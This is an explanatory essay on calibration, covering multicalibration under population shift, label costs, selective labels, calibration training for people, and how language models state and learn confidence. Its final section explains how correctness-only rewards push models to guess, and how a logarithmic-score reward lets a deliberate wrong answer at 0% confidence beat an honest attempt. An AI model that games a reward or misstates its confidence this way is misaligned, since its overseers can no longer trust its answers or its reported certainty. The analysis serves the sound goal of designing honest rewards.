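A predictor that is calibrated on type A claims and on type B claims is also calibrated on every mix of the two. Of the type A claims it gives a probability of 80%, 80% are true, and the same holds for type B, so 80% are true in any mix. This suggests asking for calibration within every subgroup that might become more common.

Requiring calibration in every possible subgroup is too much. One such subgroup is the set of claims that happen to be true, and only a predictor that gave all of them 100% would be calibrated on it. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a compromise called multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated within each subgroup in a chosen collection. The subgroups may overlap, but each must make up at least a certain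 share of the population and be identifiable from the available data.

Their original concern was fairness. A lender could predict that everyone in a poor neighbourhood has the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole but unfair to its reliable borrowers.

The method for achieving multicalibration repeatedly searches for a subgroup and a probability level where the predicted probability differs from the observed frequency, and corrects the predictions there. It stops when it finds no large discrepancy. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process eventually ends and doesn't make a good predictor much less accurate.

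Kim, Kern and colleagues (*Universal adaptability*, 2022) showed how this helps when the population changes. Moving from one population to another amounts to giving some people more weight and others less, like the 0.2 and 1.8 above. If a predictor's errors average nearly zero under every set of weights in some family, its average prediction will be nearly right in every population those weights can produce. Its builder doesn't need to know in advance which of those populations it will be used on.

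They tested this on two US health surveys with different mixes of people. In the first survey, 27.7% of people died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the second. A standard model trained on the first survey overestimated the second survey's death rate by 1.1 percentage points, while a version corrected for multicalibration was off by 0.5 points. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the correction cut the error from 6.0 points to 1.8. But for people over 75, the error rose from 0.5 points to 2.2.

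The result by Kim and colleagues covers the average outcome in the new population and doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. It uses a weaker form of multicalibration that doesn't check calibration separately at each probability level. It also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chances in both populations, and that the family of weights suits the change that occurs. In a second experiment, on voter turnout, a version that used decision trees to look for errors did badly when the population had changed in a way that trees describe poorly. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to cases where outcomes change for people with the same characteristics, by defining subgroups partly by outcome.

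### What subgroup calibration costs in labels

Kim and colleagues had about 20,000 people in the first survey and knew from official records which of them had died. Trusted labels for political claims are far scarcer. The crudest approach would be to repeat the test above for each subgroup at each probability level. With 20 separate subgroups, five levels and 69 checks per combination, that would take 6,900 checks, or about 17 years of work.

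Better methods let subgroups share labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so adding subgroups requires few extra labels. For ordinary calibration, halving the tolerated error multiplies the labels needed by four. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, halving it for multicalibration multiplies the labels needed by eight if the list of subgroups can grow as the tolerance shrinks, and that no method can do better in general.

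A predictor can achieve ordinary calibration just by always stating the base rate. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* weights each subgroup's error by the subgroup's size. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the checked claims can therefore be 30 points off and add only three points to the measured error. If that subgroup later makes up nine-tenths of the claims, the same error will add 27 points.

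Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, calculated how much pooling checked answers across different kinds of claim can help. Suppose there are 300 kinds of claim with 16 checked answers each, and the predictor ranks claims correctly within each kind even where its numbers are off. Recalibrating each kind using only its own 16 answers leaves an avoidable Brier score of about 0.16. Pooling all 4,800 answers reduces this to about 0.0035 for the part of the correction that all kinds share. But if one kind is generally more accurate than another, that difference has to be learned from the 16 answers, which can add up to 0.06. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

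The number of labels needed also depends on what the probabilities are for. If an editor uses them only to decide whether to publish a claim or check it first, they don't have to be calibrated at every level. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, explain that it is enough for the average stated probability to match the actual frequency among the cases that lead to each decision. With two possible decisions, each subgroup has two conditions to meet instead of one for every probability level, and halving the tolerated error takes only four times as many labels.

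No number of labels helps if the list of subgroups omits the one that matters. Romney's claim belongs to several groups, including claims about state budgets, politicians' boasts about their own records, and claims whose verdict depends on whether the checker adjusts for inflation. A predictor could be calibrated on the first two groups and badly miscalibrated on the third, which hardly anyone would have thought to list before Jacobson did the research. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every claim belongs to many groups with different frequencies of truth, and the data don't determine which group is the right one for judging it.

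### Sixteen labels can help before a thousand can prove anything

Afrin and Shihab's experiment shows what a small number of labels can do. Language models judged another model's answers on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarizing, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared two formulas for recalibrating these probabilities. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, which pulls probabilities towards 50% or pushes them away from it. Platt scaling adds a second number, which moves them all up or down.

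The table shows the average results for the eight small models in the main test. A negative change is an improvement.

| Formula | Checked answers used | Change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | Pooled from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the target task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
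| Platt | 16 from the target task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen checked answers from the target task worked at least as well for calibration as larger numbers from other tasks, although for temperature scaling the difference is well within the margin of error. Platt scaling got worse than temperature scaling did when it was fitted on one task and applied to another, probably because its second parameter depends on how often answers are correct on the first task, and that rate can be very different on the second.

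These models were poor predictors. Their average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, and the best correction only lowered it to about 0.24. Moving very overconfident predictions towards 50% helps on almost any task, so the success of temperature scaling here is little evidence that it would help better predictors. With four somewhat stronger models, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the score worse in 55% of cases, while using 16 answers from the target task still improved it by 0.118 on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading model tested, showed the same pattern, but that is weak evidence because it is one model and more than a year old.

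Afrin and Shihab also built a test to prove when a borrowed correction had failed, which they defined as leaving a calibration error of more than ten points. In simulations based on their data, nearly all the corrections had failed. The test detected none of these failures with up to 256 labels from each task, and only 13% with 1,024. The test is conservative and uses only averages, so a more sensitive one would need fewer labels. Still, proving that a correction failed should take more labels than making a useful one, because a correction is worth using if it probably helps, while a proof has to rule out chance. At five hours per label, 16 labels take only two weeks.

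Other results are mixed, which fits the theory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed one model's calibration error on images under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a recalibration method for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. The method consistently reduced calibration error in simulations of this kind of shift. Larger models may also cope better without recalibration. According to the review of earlier work in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models trained on more data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

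### Checked questions are not a random sample

Even before the mix of questions changes in later use, the checked questions are often unrepresentative, because something other than chance decided which ones got an answer. This is called the selective labels problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them. In medicine, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone ever observes the outcome. For patients whose outcome was missing, the researchers had to rely on experts' guesses.

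Political claims are filtered in a similar way. Fact-checkers can rate a claim about state spending because budget figures exist. They have a much harder time rating a claim about a private conversation, and they have little reason to check a claim that nobody doubts. A predictor calibrated on PolitiFact's ratings is therefore calibrated on claims that were doubtful enough to check and had enough evidence to settle them.

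Suppose a predictor gives an 80% probability to each of 1,000 claims, of which only 200 can be checked, and 160 of those turn out true. The share of true claims among those checked matches the prediction exactly, but the other 800 could all be false or all be true, so the share among the full 1,000 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Checking the 200 more carefully doesn't narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) makes the same point about rare, severe losses, where selective observation leaves a range of risks compatible with the recorded outcomes.

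Narrowing the range requires an assumption, usually that checked and unchecked cases with the same recorded features are alike (called missing at random). Under that assumption, reweighting works much as it does for covariate shift, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the two to evaluate predictions in a population with no observed outcomes. The assumption fails if whoever chooses the cases knows something that isn't in the records. For example, a judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and a journalist may pick a claim because a source has hinted that it is false. In such cases, the data determine performance only to within a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

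A predictor can also create the problem. The system in the first section skipped checks wherever it was sure, so its overconfidence went unnoticed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model accepts only one type of applicant and everyone it accepts turns out well. The data it collects look perfect but contain nothing about the people it turned away. Checking some predictions at random, whatever their stated probability, prevents this problem for claims that can be checked. For claims that nobody can check, the only evidence comes from claims that seem similar, plus an argument that they are similar enough.

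## Trivia and estimation exercises as training for people

People who want to make better probability estimates usually practise on trivia. They can check each answer in an almanac in seconds, so they can collect the 69 checked answers in an afternoon, compared with 345 hours for claims like Romney's. Whether this practice helps with the target questions depends on what people learn from it.

### How calibration training works

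A typical exercise asks whether London or New York is farther north. The trainee picks one and states the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. Most people start out overconfident. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) cites a 1977 experiment in which people were 72.4% confident on average but got only 63.8% of the answers right. Other exercises ask for a range, such as two years between which the trainee is 90% sure Shakespeare was born.

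After a batch of questions, the trainer groups the answers by stated probability and shows the trainee what share of each group was right. Psychologists call this performance feedback, to distinguish it from outcome feedback, which gives only the right answer to each question. Studies disagree about whether outcome feedback improves calibration.

The main argument for trivia is that it teaches people what a stated 90% means. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggest that people are miscalibrated partly because they are bad at turning a feeling of confidence into a number. Practice can correct that. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, an account by someone who took such training, says that people can answer hundreds of questions in a few hours. A trainee might discover that their 80% answers are right only 65% of the time, and learn to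 say 65% when they feel that confident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues that organizations should spend less effort on naming more biases and more on a clear test of people's judgment, like an optician's chart for eyesight.

Some courses also teach techniques for choosing a confidence level. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course that teaches two of them. In the equivalent bet, trainees imagine two ways to win $1,000. They can bet that their answer is right, or spin a wheel that pays with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Trainees who would rather spin the wheel have overstated their confidence and should lower it until they have no preference. In a premortem, trainees assume that their answer is wrong, explain how that could have happened,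 and adjust.

### The 1980 training experiments

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980) is the classic test of such training. In the first experiment, people made 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others.

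The improvement was fast, which suggests that people mainly learned to lower all their probabilities. One report on 200 answers is enough for them to learn that their probabilities are all too high, but learning which answers deserve more confidence than others would probably take longer.

A few months later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) followed up with *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, which gave 500 two-answer questions to three groups. One had no training, and another had taken the training 3 to 12 months before. The third was eight people who researched probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The calibration error in this table is the miscalibration part of the Brier score.

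| Group | Answers right | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (12 people) | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained (15 people) | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Researchers (8 people) | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The trained group had about half the calibration error of the others. The researchers knew a lot about overconfidence, but they all overcorrected and became underconfident, and their calibration error was about as large as that of untrained people.

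### The hard-easy effect

The last column of the table gives reason to doubt the trained group's success. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because their confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured sensitivity, the change in average confidence divided by the change in accuracy, by sorting their questions into easy and hard in advance. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and counted as easy if one number was much larger than the other. People got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. The ideal sensitivity is 1. The trained group's was 0.30, which means that a 20-point drop in percentage accuracy would lower their average confidence by only 6 points.

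Someone with low sensitivity is well calibrated at only one level of difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 78% right, and trained people on one where they got about 63% right. The trained group got 67% right on this test, close to that 63% and the same as in the last round of its training. The researchers concluded that the trained group might have seemed better calibrated only because the test happened to be of suitable difficulty. Training had lowered people's confidence without making them better at noticing which questions were hard.

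Part of the hard-easy effect is statistical. If people's stated confidence contains random error, it follows difficulty imperfectly, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones even if nobody tends to exaggerate. Many studies made the effect look larger by classifying the questions people got wrong most often as hard, which counted bad luck as difficulty. Sorting the questions by difficulty in advance avoids this second problem.

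### Are people overconfident, or are the questions tricky?

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argued that much of the overconfidence found with trivia came from how researchers picked the questions. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on clues that have worked before. For instance, a German city with a football team in the top league is usually larger than one without. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, this clue gave the right answer 91% of the time. Someone who relies on it and states 91% confidence will be calibrated on randomly chosen pairs of cities.

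Quiz writers like questions where the usual clues mislead. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone wrongly picks New York, and a quiz is much more likely to include this question than the same one about Berlin and Rome.

They tested the theory on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. Each student answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more people. The city questions covered every pair from a random sample of 25 cities.

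| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right | Right when 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, picked by researchers | 66.7% | 52.9% | 72.4% |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | 90.8% |

Average overconfidence disappeared on the random pairs, although answers given with 100% confidence were still wrong 9% of the time. In a second experiment with 97 other students, overconfidence was about 2 to 4 percentage points on random pairs and 14 to 16 on general knowledge questions.

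The students also seemed to expect quizzes to contain trick questions. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On general knowledge, their estimates were only about one answer too low on average, even though their confidence in individual answers was far too high. On the random pairs, their estimates were about nine answers too low, even though their individual probabilities were accurate.

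The general-knowledge questions differed from the city questions in subject as well as selection. To check whether subject explained the result, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that students had found as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence returned. But choosing questions because students did badly on them lowers accuracy by design, so this check shows that selection can cause overconfidence, not that it did so in the general-knowledge set.

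The Swedish psychologist Peter Juslin made a similar argument. In 2000, he and two colleagues pooled many earlier experiments and found average overconfidence of about nine percentage points on selected questions and about one on representative samples. Critics of this argument also used random samples. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly chosen US states and still found overconfidence, especially on education levels, about which people knew little. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues used questions sampled at random from many topics and found little overconfidence on two-answer questions but a great deal when people gave ranges. The choice of questions therefore explains much of the overconfidence on two-answer trivia, but it doesn't explain why people give ranges that are far too narrow.

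This matters when choosing practice questions, because some target questions resemble quiz questions more than others. Fact-checkers mostly pick doubtful claims, so a reader who is calibrated on ordinary political statements may be overconfident on the ones PolitiFact checks. Someone trained on tricky trivia could doubt ordinary statements too much.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and feedback

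Professions differ greatly in calibration, and the usual explanation is feedback. US weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain since 1965, and they learn within a day or so whether it rained. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who studied such forecasters in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) and later work, found that the probabilities stated in Chicago rain forecasts closely matched how often it rained. Kelly and Mandel list experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors as other well-calibrated groups that get quick feedback.

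Doctors often do much worse. In 1981, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published a study of 1,531 patients who had come to a clinic with a cough. Before seeing an X-ray, doctors gave the probability that each patient had pneumonia. Of the patients given the highest probabilities, which averaged about 88%, fewer than 20% had pneumonia.

Feedback may not be the only reason for the difference. Pneumonia was rare among these patients, and missing it is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some doctors may have stated how worried they were rather than how likely they thought it was. Weather forecasters also predict the same kind of event every day, with good instruments and models. A lack of feedback doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Intelligence analysts rarely get timely feedback, but an analysis of more than 2,000 of their forecasts, which Kelly and Mandel cite, found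 that they were underconfident.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described when to trust an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They came from opposing traditions, as Kahneman studied errors of judgment and Klein studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The expert's field must have regularities that make events predictable from the available clues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighting and much of medicine have such regularities, but Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting lacks them. They also warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the conditions hold.

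Slow judgments usually fail the second condition, even where the first holds. Political budgets may follow regular patterns, but a person who judges claims about them and seldom finds out whether the claims were true can't learn how reliable their impressions are. Trivia gives quick, clear feedback, but on a different subject.

### Does trivia training carry over?

Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts two short tests before and after the commercial course, which takes three to four hours. Both tests were about the populations of large cities. One had 20 true-or-false questions, and the other asked for 20 ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the right number.

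Averaged over the two tests, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure was small because opposite errors cancelled out. The analysts started out overconfident about ranges and underconfident about true-or-false statements. The course made them less confident on both, which improved their calibration on the ranges but worsened it on the statements. The average size of an analyst's error on each test, regardless of direction, was still 19 points after training.

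Improvement on one test was also almost uncorrelated with improvement on the other (−0.06). Kelly and Mandel took this as evidence that the course had only lowered people's confidence, not taught them a general skill. This is weak evidence, because on a 20-question test, chance alone typically moves a person's share of right answers by about nine percentage points, which could hide a real relationship. The opposite effects on the two tests are much better evidence, although there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the change could have come from taking the tests twice.

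*Components of probability judgment accuracy* (Ronis and Yates, 1987) makes the most direct comparison of trivia with forecasting. It asked the same people for probabilities on general-knowledge questions and on the winners of basketball games. On trivia, people picked the right answer more often but were more overconfident and worse calibrated. Those who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the other, but other aspects of their performance were only weakly related across tasks. A trivia score can therefore help identify confident people, but it is a poor guide to whether their confidence in forecasts will be justified.

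Calibration and discrimination also seem to need different training. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared feedback on performance with feedback about the subject matter. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination, and feedback about the subject did the reverse. Practising on trivia may therefore teach people to state lower probabilities for political claims, but it won't teach them which claims are true.

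### Training that improved real forecasts

The best evidence that training can improve real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and the volunteers then forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. The project added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so this table halves its Brier scores to match the scale used here.

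| Tournament | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

These are good results for training that took less than an hour. Previous tournament experience, by contrast, did not significantly improve people's scores. Chang and colleagues report that the training improved both calibration and discrimination. They also cite an analysis of the same competition, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and Minster, 2017), as finding that the training reduced overconfidence.

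But the training was very different from a trivia course. Besides explaining the difference between calibration and discrimination, it taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average independent evidence, use statistical models and update on news. In the last tournament, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts based on comparisons with similar events scored best. This doesn't prove that the comparisons caused the accuracy, since forecasters may have used them mostly on questions with an obvious comparison.

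Some of the benefit came from effort. In 2013–14, trained forecasters made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, and the others made 1.9. The project scored each forecast for every day it stood, so people who revised theirs as news arrived had an advantage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of better calibration from that of more frequent updating. It also didn't compare the training with an hour of trivia.

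### Learning from an AI's stated confidence

A newer idea is to let people learn from an AI system's probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested this on 300 novices, who gave the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a type that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 pictures and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead. In the final test, they saw neither the right answers nor the AI's predictions.

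The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers showed its predictions to three groups. The first saw its original probabilities, which were much too cautious for such an accurate system. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the AI's verdict on each cell.

Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors barely changed. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, so the cautious probabilities were a better example for them to follow than the well-calibrated ones. Calculated from the parts of the score that the researchers report, this group's Brier score was about 0.255 before it saw the AI's probabilities and about 0.22 afterwards. The first score is slightly worse than the score for always answering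 50%.

As with trivia training, people seem to have learned a general level of caution. If they had learned which cells were hard to judge, their discrimination should have improved more than that of the group that saw only verdicts, but there was no clear difference. The experiment tested people in the same session and on the same task, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other tasks. It also suggests that an AI cautious enough to help a novice could make an expert underconfident, as the commercial course did to analysts on true-or-false questions.

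### What trivia leaves out

Slow judgments require people to gather evidence, and their confidence can grow faster than their accuracy as they do. A trivia quiz that forbids looking things up gives no practice in avoiding this, because it tests only what people already know. In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient. Between the first part and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28% and their average confidence from 33% to 53%. Ought's pilot had a similar result on political statements.

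Trivia questions also have undisputed answers. Even the blood-cell experiment used only pictures that three specialists had agreed on. A person judging a claim like Romney's also has to guess how the checker will interpret it, including whether to adjust for inflation.

A multiple-choice question lists all the possible answers, so trainees never have to leave room for something they haven't thought of. People are bad at leaving enough room. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide up the probability among reasons why a car might not start. People who saw a full list gave "all other problems" about 8%. People who saw a list with several major causes removed should have given that category about 47%, but they gave it only 14%.

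People rarely have a stake in a trivia question such as whether London is north of New York, but they often want a political claim to be true or fear the consequences of a wrong forecast. Kelly and Mandel cite research in which analysts were most underconfident where they were most likely to be held accountable. They note that this pressure was largely absent from their own tests, so a quiz may not show how the same analysts will behave at work. Trivia does bring out a milder form of bias. Koriat and colleagues found that people look for evidence for the answer they have already chosen, and that writing down reasons against it improves their calibration.

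Finally, trivia feedback arrives before people have moved on to other questions. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that delay matters even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose 20 claims about a state's budget all depend on the same accounting rule, and an analyst is 80% sure they understand it. The analyst should give each claim 80%. But the claims will turn out either all true or all false, so the results can't match the stated probability. An analyst who learned the first verdict before judging the second claim would adjust the remaining probabilities. If the verdicts come years later or never, even a careful analyst should expect good calibration only on claims that are independent of one another. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

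## Question-answering tests and the calibration of language models

Developers train and test language models on much the same trivia questions that psychologists give people. A computer can grade short answers instantly, so a model can get feedback on 20,000 questions where a person gets a few hundred. But people also want models to write long reports and research proofs, which take experts hours to check, and calibration learned on trivia may not carry over to that work. A model can also give a probability in several ways, and these don't always agree.

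### Getting a probability out of a language model

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest way to estimate the model's confidence in an answer is to use these probabilities directly. If a multiple-choice question has lettered options, the probability of "B" as the next token can serve as the probability that option B is right.

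This answer likelihood works less well for open-ended questions. When asked who the first US president was, a model may split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings, so each gets a low probability even though they all name the same person. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. On questions with short answers, this worked better when they first showed the model several of its own attempts.

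Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80%". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that this works for any system that writes text, including one that looks things up with other software and so has no usable likelihood for its final answer.

A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree. Agreement is easy to measure for dates but not for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. Developers can instead check one proof many times and count how many checks it passes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that checks each proof 64 times. It accepts the proof only if at least 60 checks return a readable score and all of those scores are positive. Even unanimous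 approval can be wrong, because checks by the same model tend to share its mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 64 checks provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Training the probe requires answers that somebody has already checked.

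The wording of a question can change the result. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal. When the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the question, the same model claimed not to know.

A single probability also can't show why a model is uncertain. Suppose fact-checkers are evenly split on some claims and unanimous on others, but the model can't predict which verdict the unanimous checkers reached. It can assign 50% to both kinds of claim and be perfectly calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by collecting two independent answers to each training question and training the model to predict the second answer both with and without seeing the first. Seeing one checker's "true" verdict raises the predicted probability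 of a second "true" verdict to 100% when the checkers all agree, but leaves it at 50% when they are evenly split.

If p is the probability of a verdict before the model sees the first answer, and p′ is its probability after the first checker has given that same verdict, then

p(p′ − p)

is the variance of the true probability around p, provided the model is calibrated on pairs. This is 0 for the disputed claims and 0.25 for the others, which means the model's 50% is typically off by 50 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous images, artificial text and a navigation task. For slow judgments it would double the cost of labels, but the second label would also show how often experts disagree.

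### What carried over in 2022 and 2023

The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested at Anthropic was well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt included lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the model less accurate and worse calibrated, because it chose that option too rarely. People made a similar mistake with the list of reasons why a car might not start.

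The team then trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the training label. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the first four tasks together. Discrimination here is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a question it can usually answer than to one it usually can't, so random guessing would get 0.5.

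| Task | Discrimination, trivia training | Discrimination, broader training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

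Discrimination carried over better than calibration. After trivia training, the model was very good at telling which arithmetic questions it could answer, but its Brier score there was more than four times as high as after broader training. On passages, it gave almost everything a low probability, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The direction of the error was also hard to predict. On the school maths problems, which were new to it in both cases, the model was mostly underconfident after trivia training and overconfident after broader training.

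Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The correct confidence for each question was GPT-3's actual success rate on questions of that type. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. These are the Brier scores:

| Method | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
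|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "true", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Answer likelihood, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The three methods ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. Stating confidence as a number worked best on questions with several answers, but on multiplication and division it did no better than giving the same confidence every time. GPT-3 typically got 21% of the training questions right and 65% of the questions with several answers, so the low confidence it learned in training was too low for the latter.

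OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that later training can also worsen calibration. GPT-4's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions was 0.007 before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and 0.074 afterwards. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The evaluation covered only multiple-choice questions, and the paper described the calibration of longer answers as an open area of research.

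### How rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

One likely reason for such damage is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0, a guess with probability p of being right gets p on average. A model trained to maximize this reward should therefore guess even when it has a 1% chance of being right. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence accurate.

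A penalty for wrong answers makes some guesses score worse on average than not answering. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses k and not answering scores 0, the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − k(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 95% for a penalty of 19. But a model trained this way has to learn only whether p is above the threshold, not the value of p.

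Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the squared error from its reward. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². Using the formula for the expected Brier score from the first section, the expected reward is

p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so stating that chance gives the highest expected score for a given answer. The first term grows with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the expected score. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

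The formula has to keep the reward for correctness, because with the squared error alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. If the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaces the squared error, a deliberate mistake can again score better than an honest attempt, even with the reward for correctness, because the logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 for an honest attempt stated with 50% confidence, and 0 for a deliberate mistake stated with 0% confidence.

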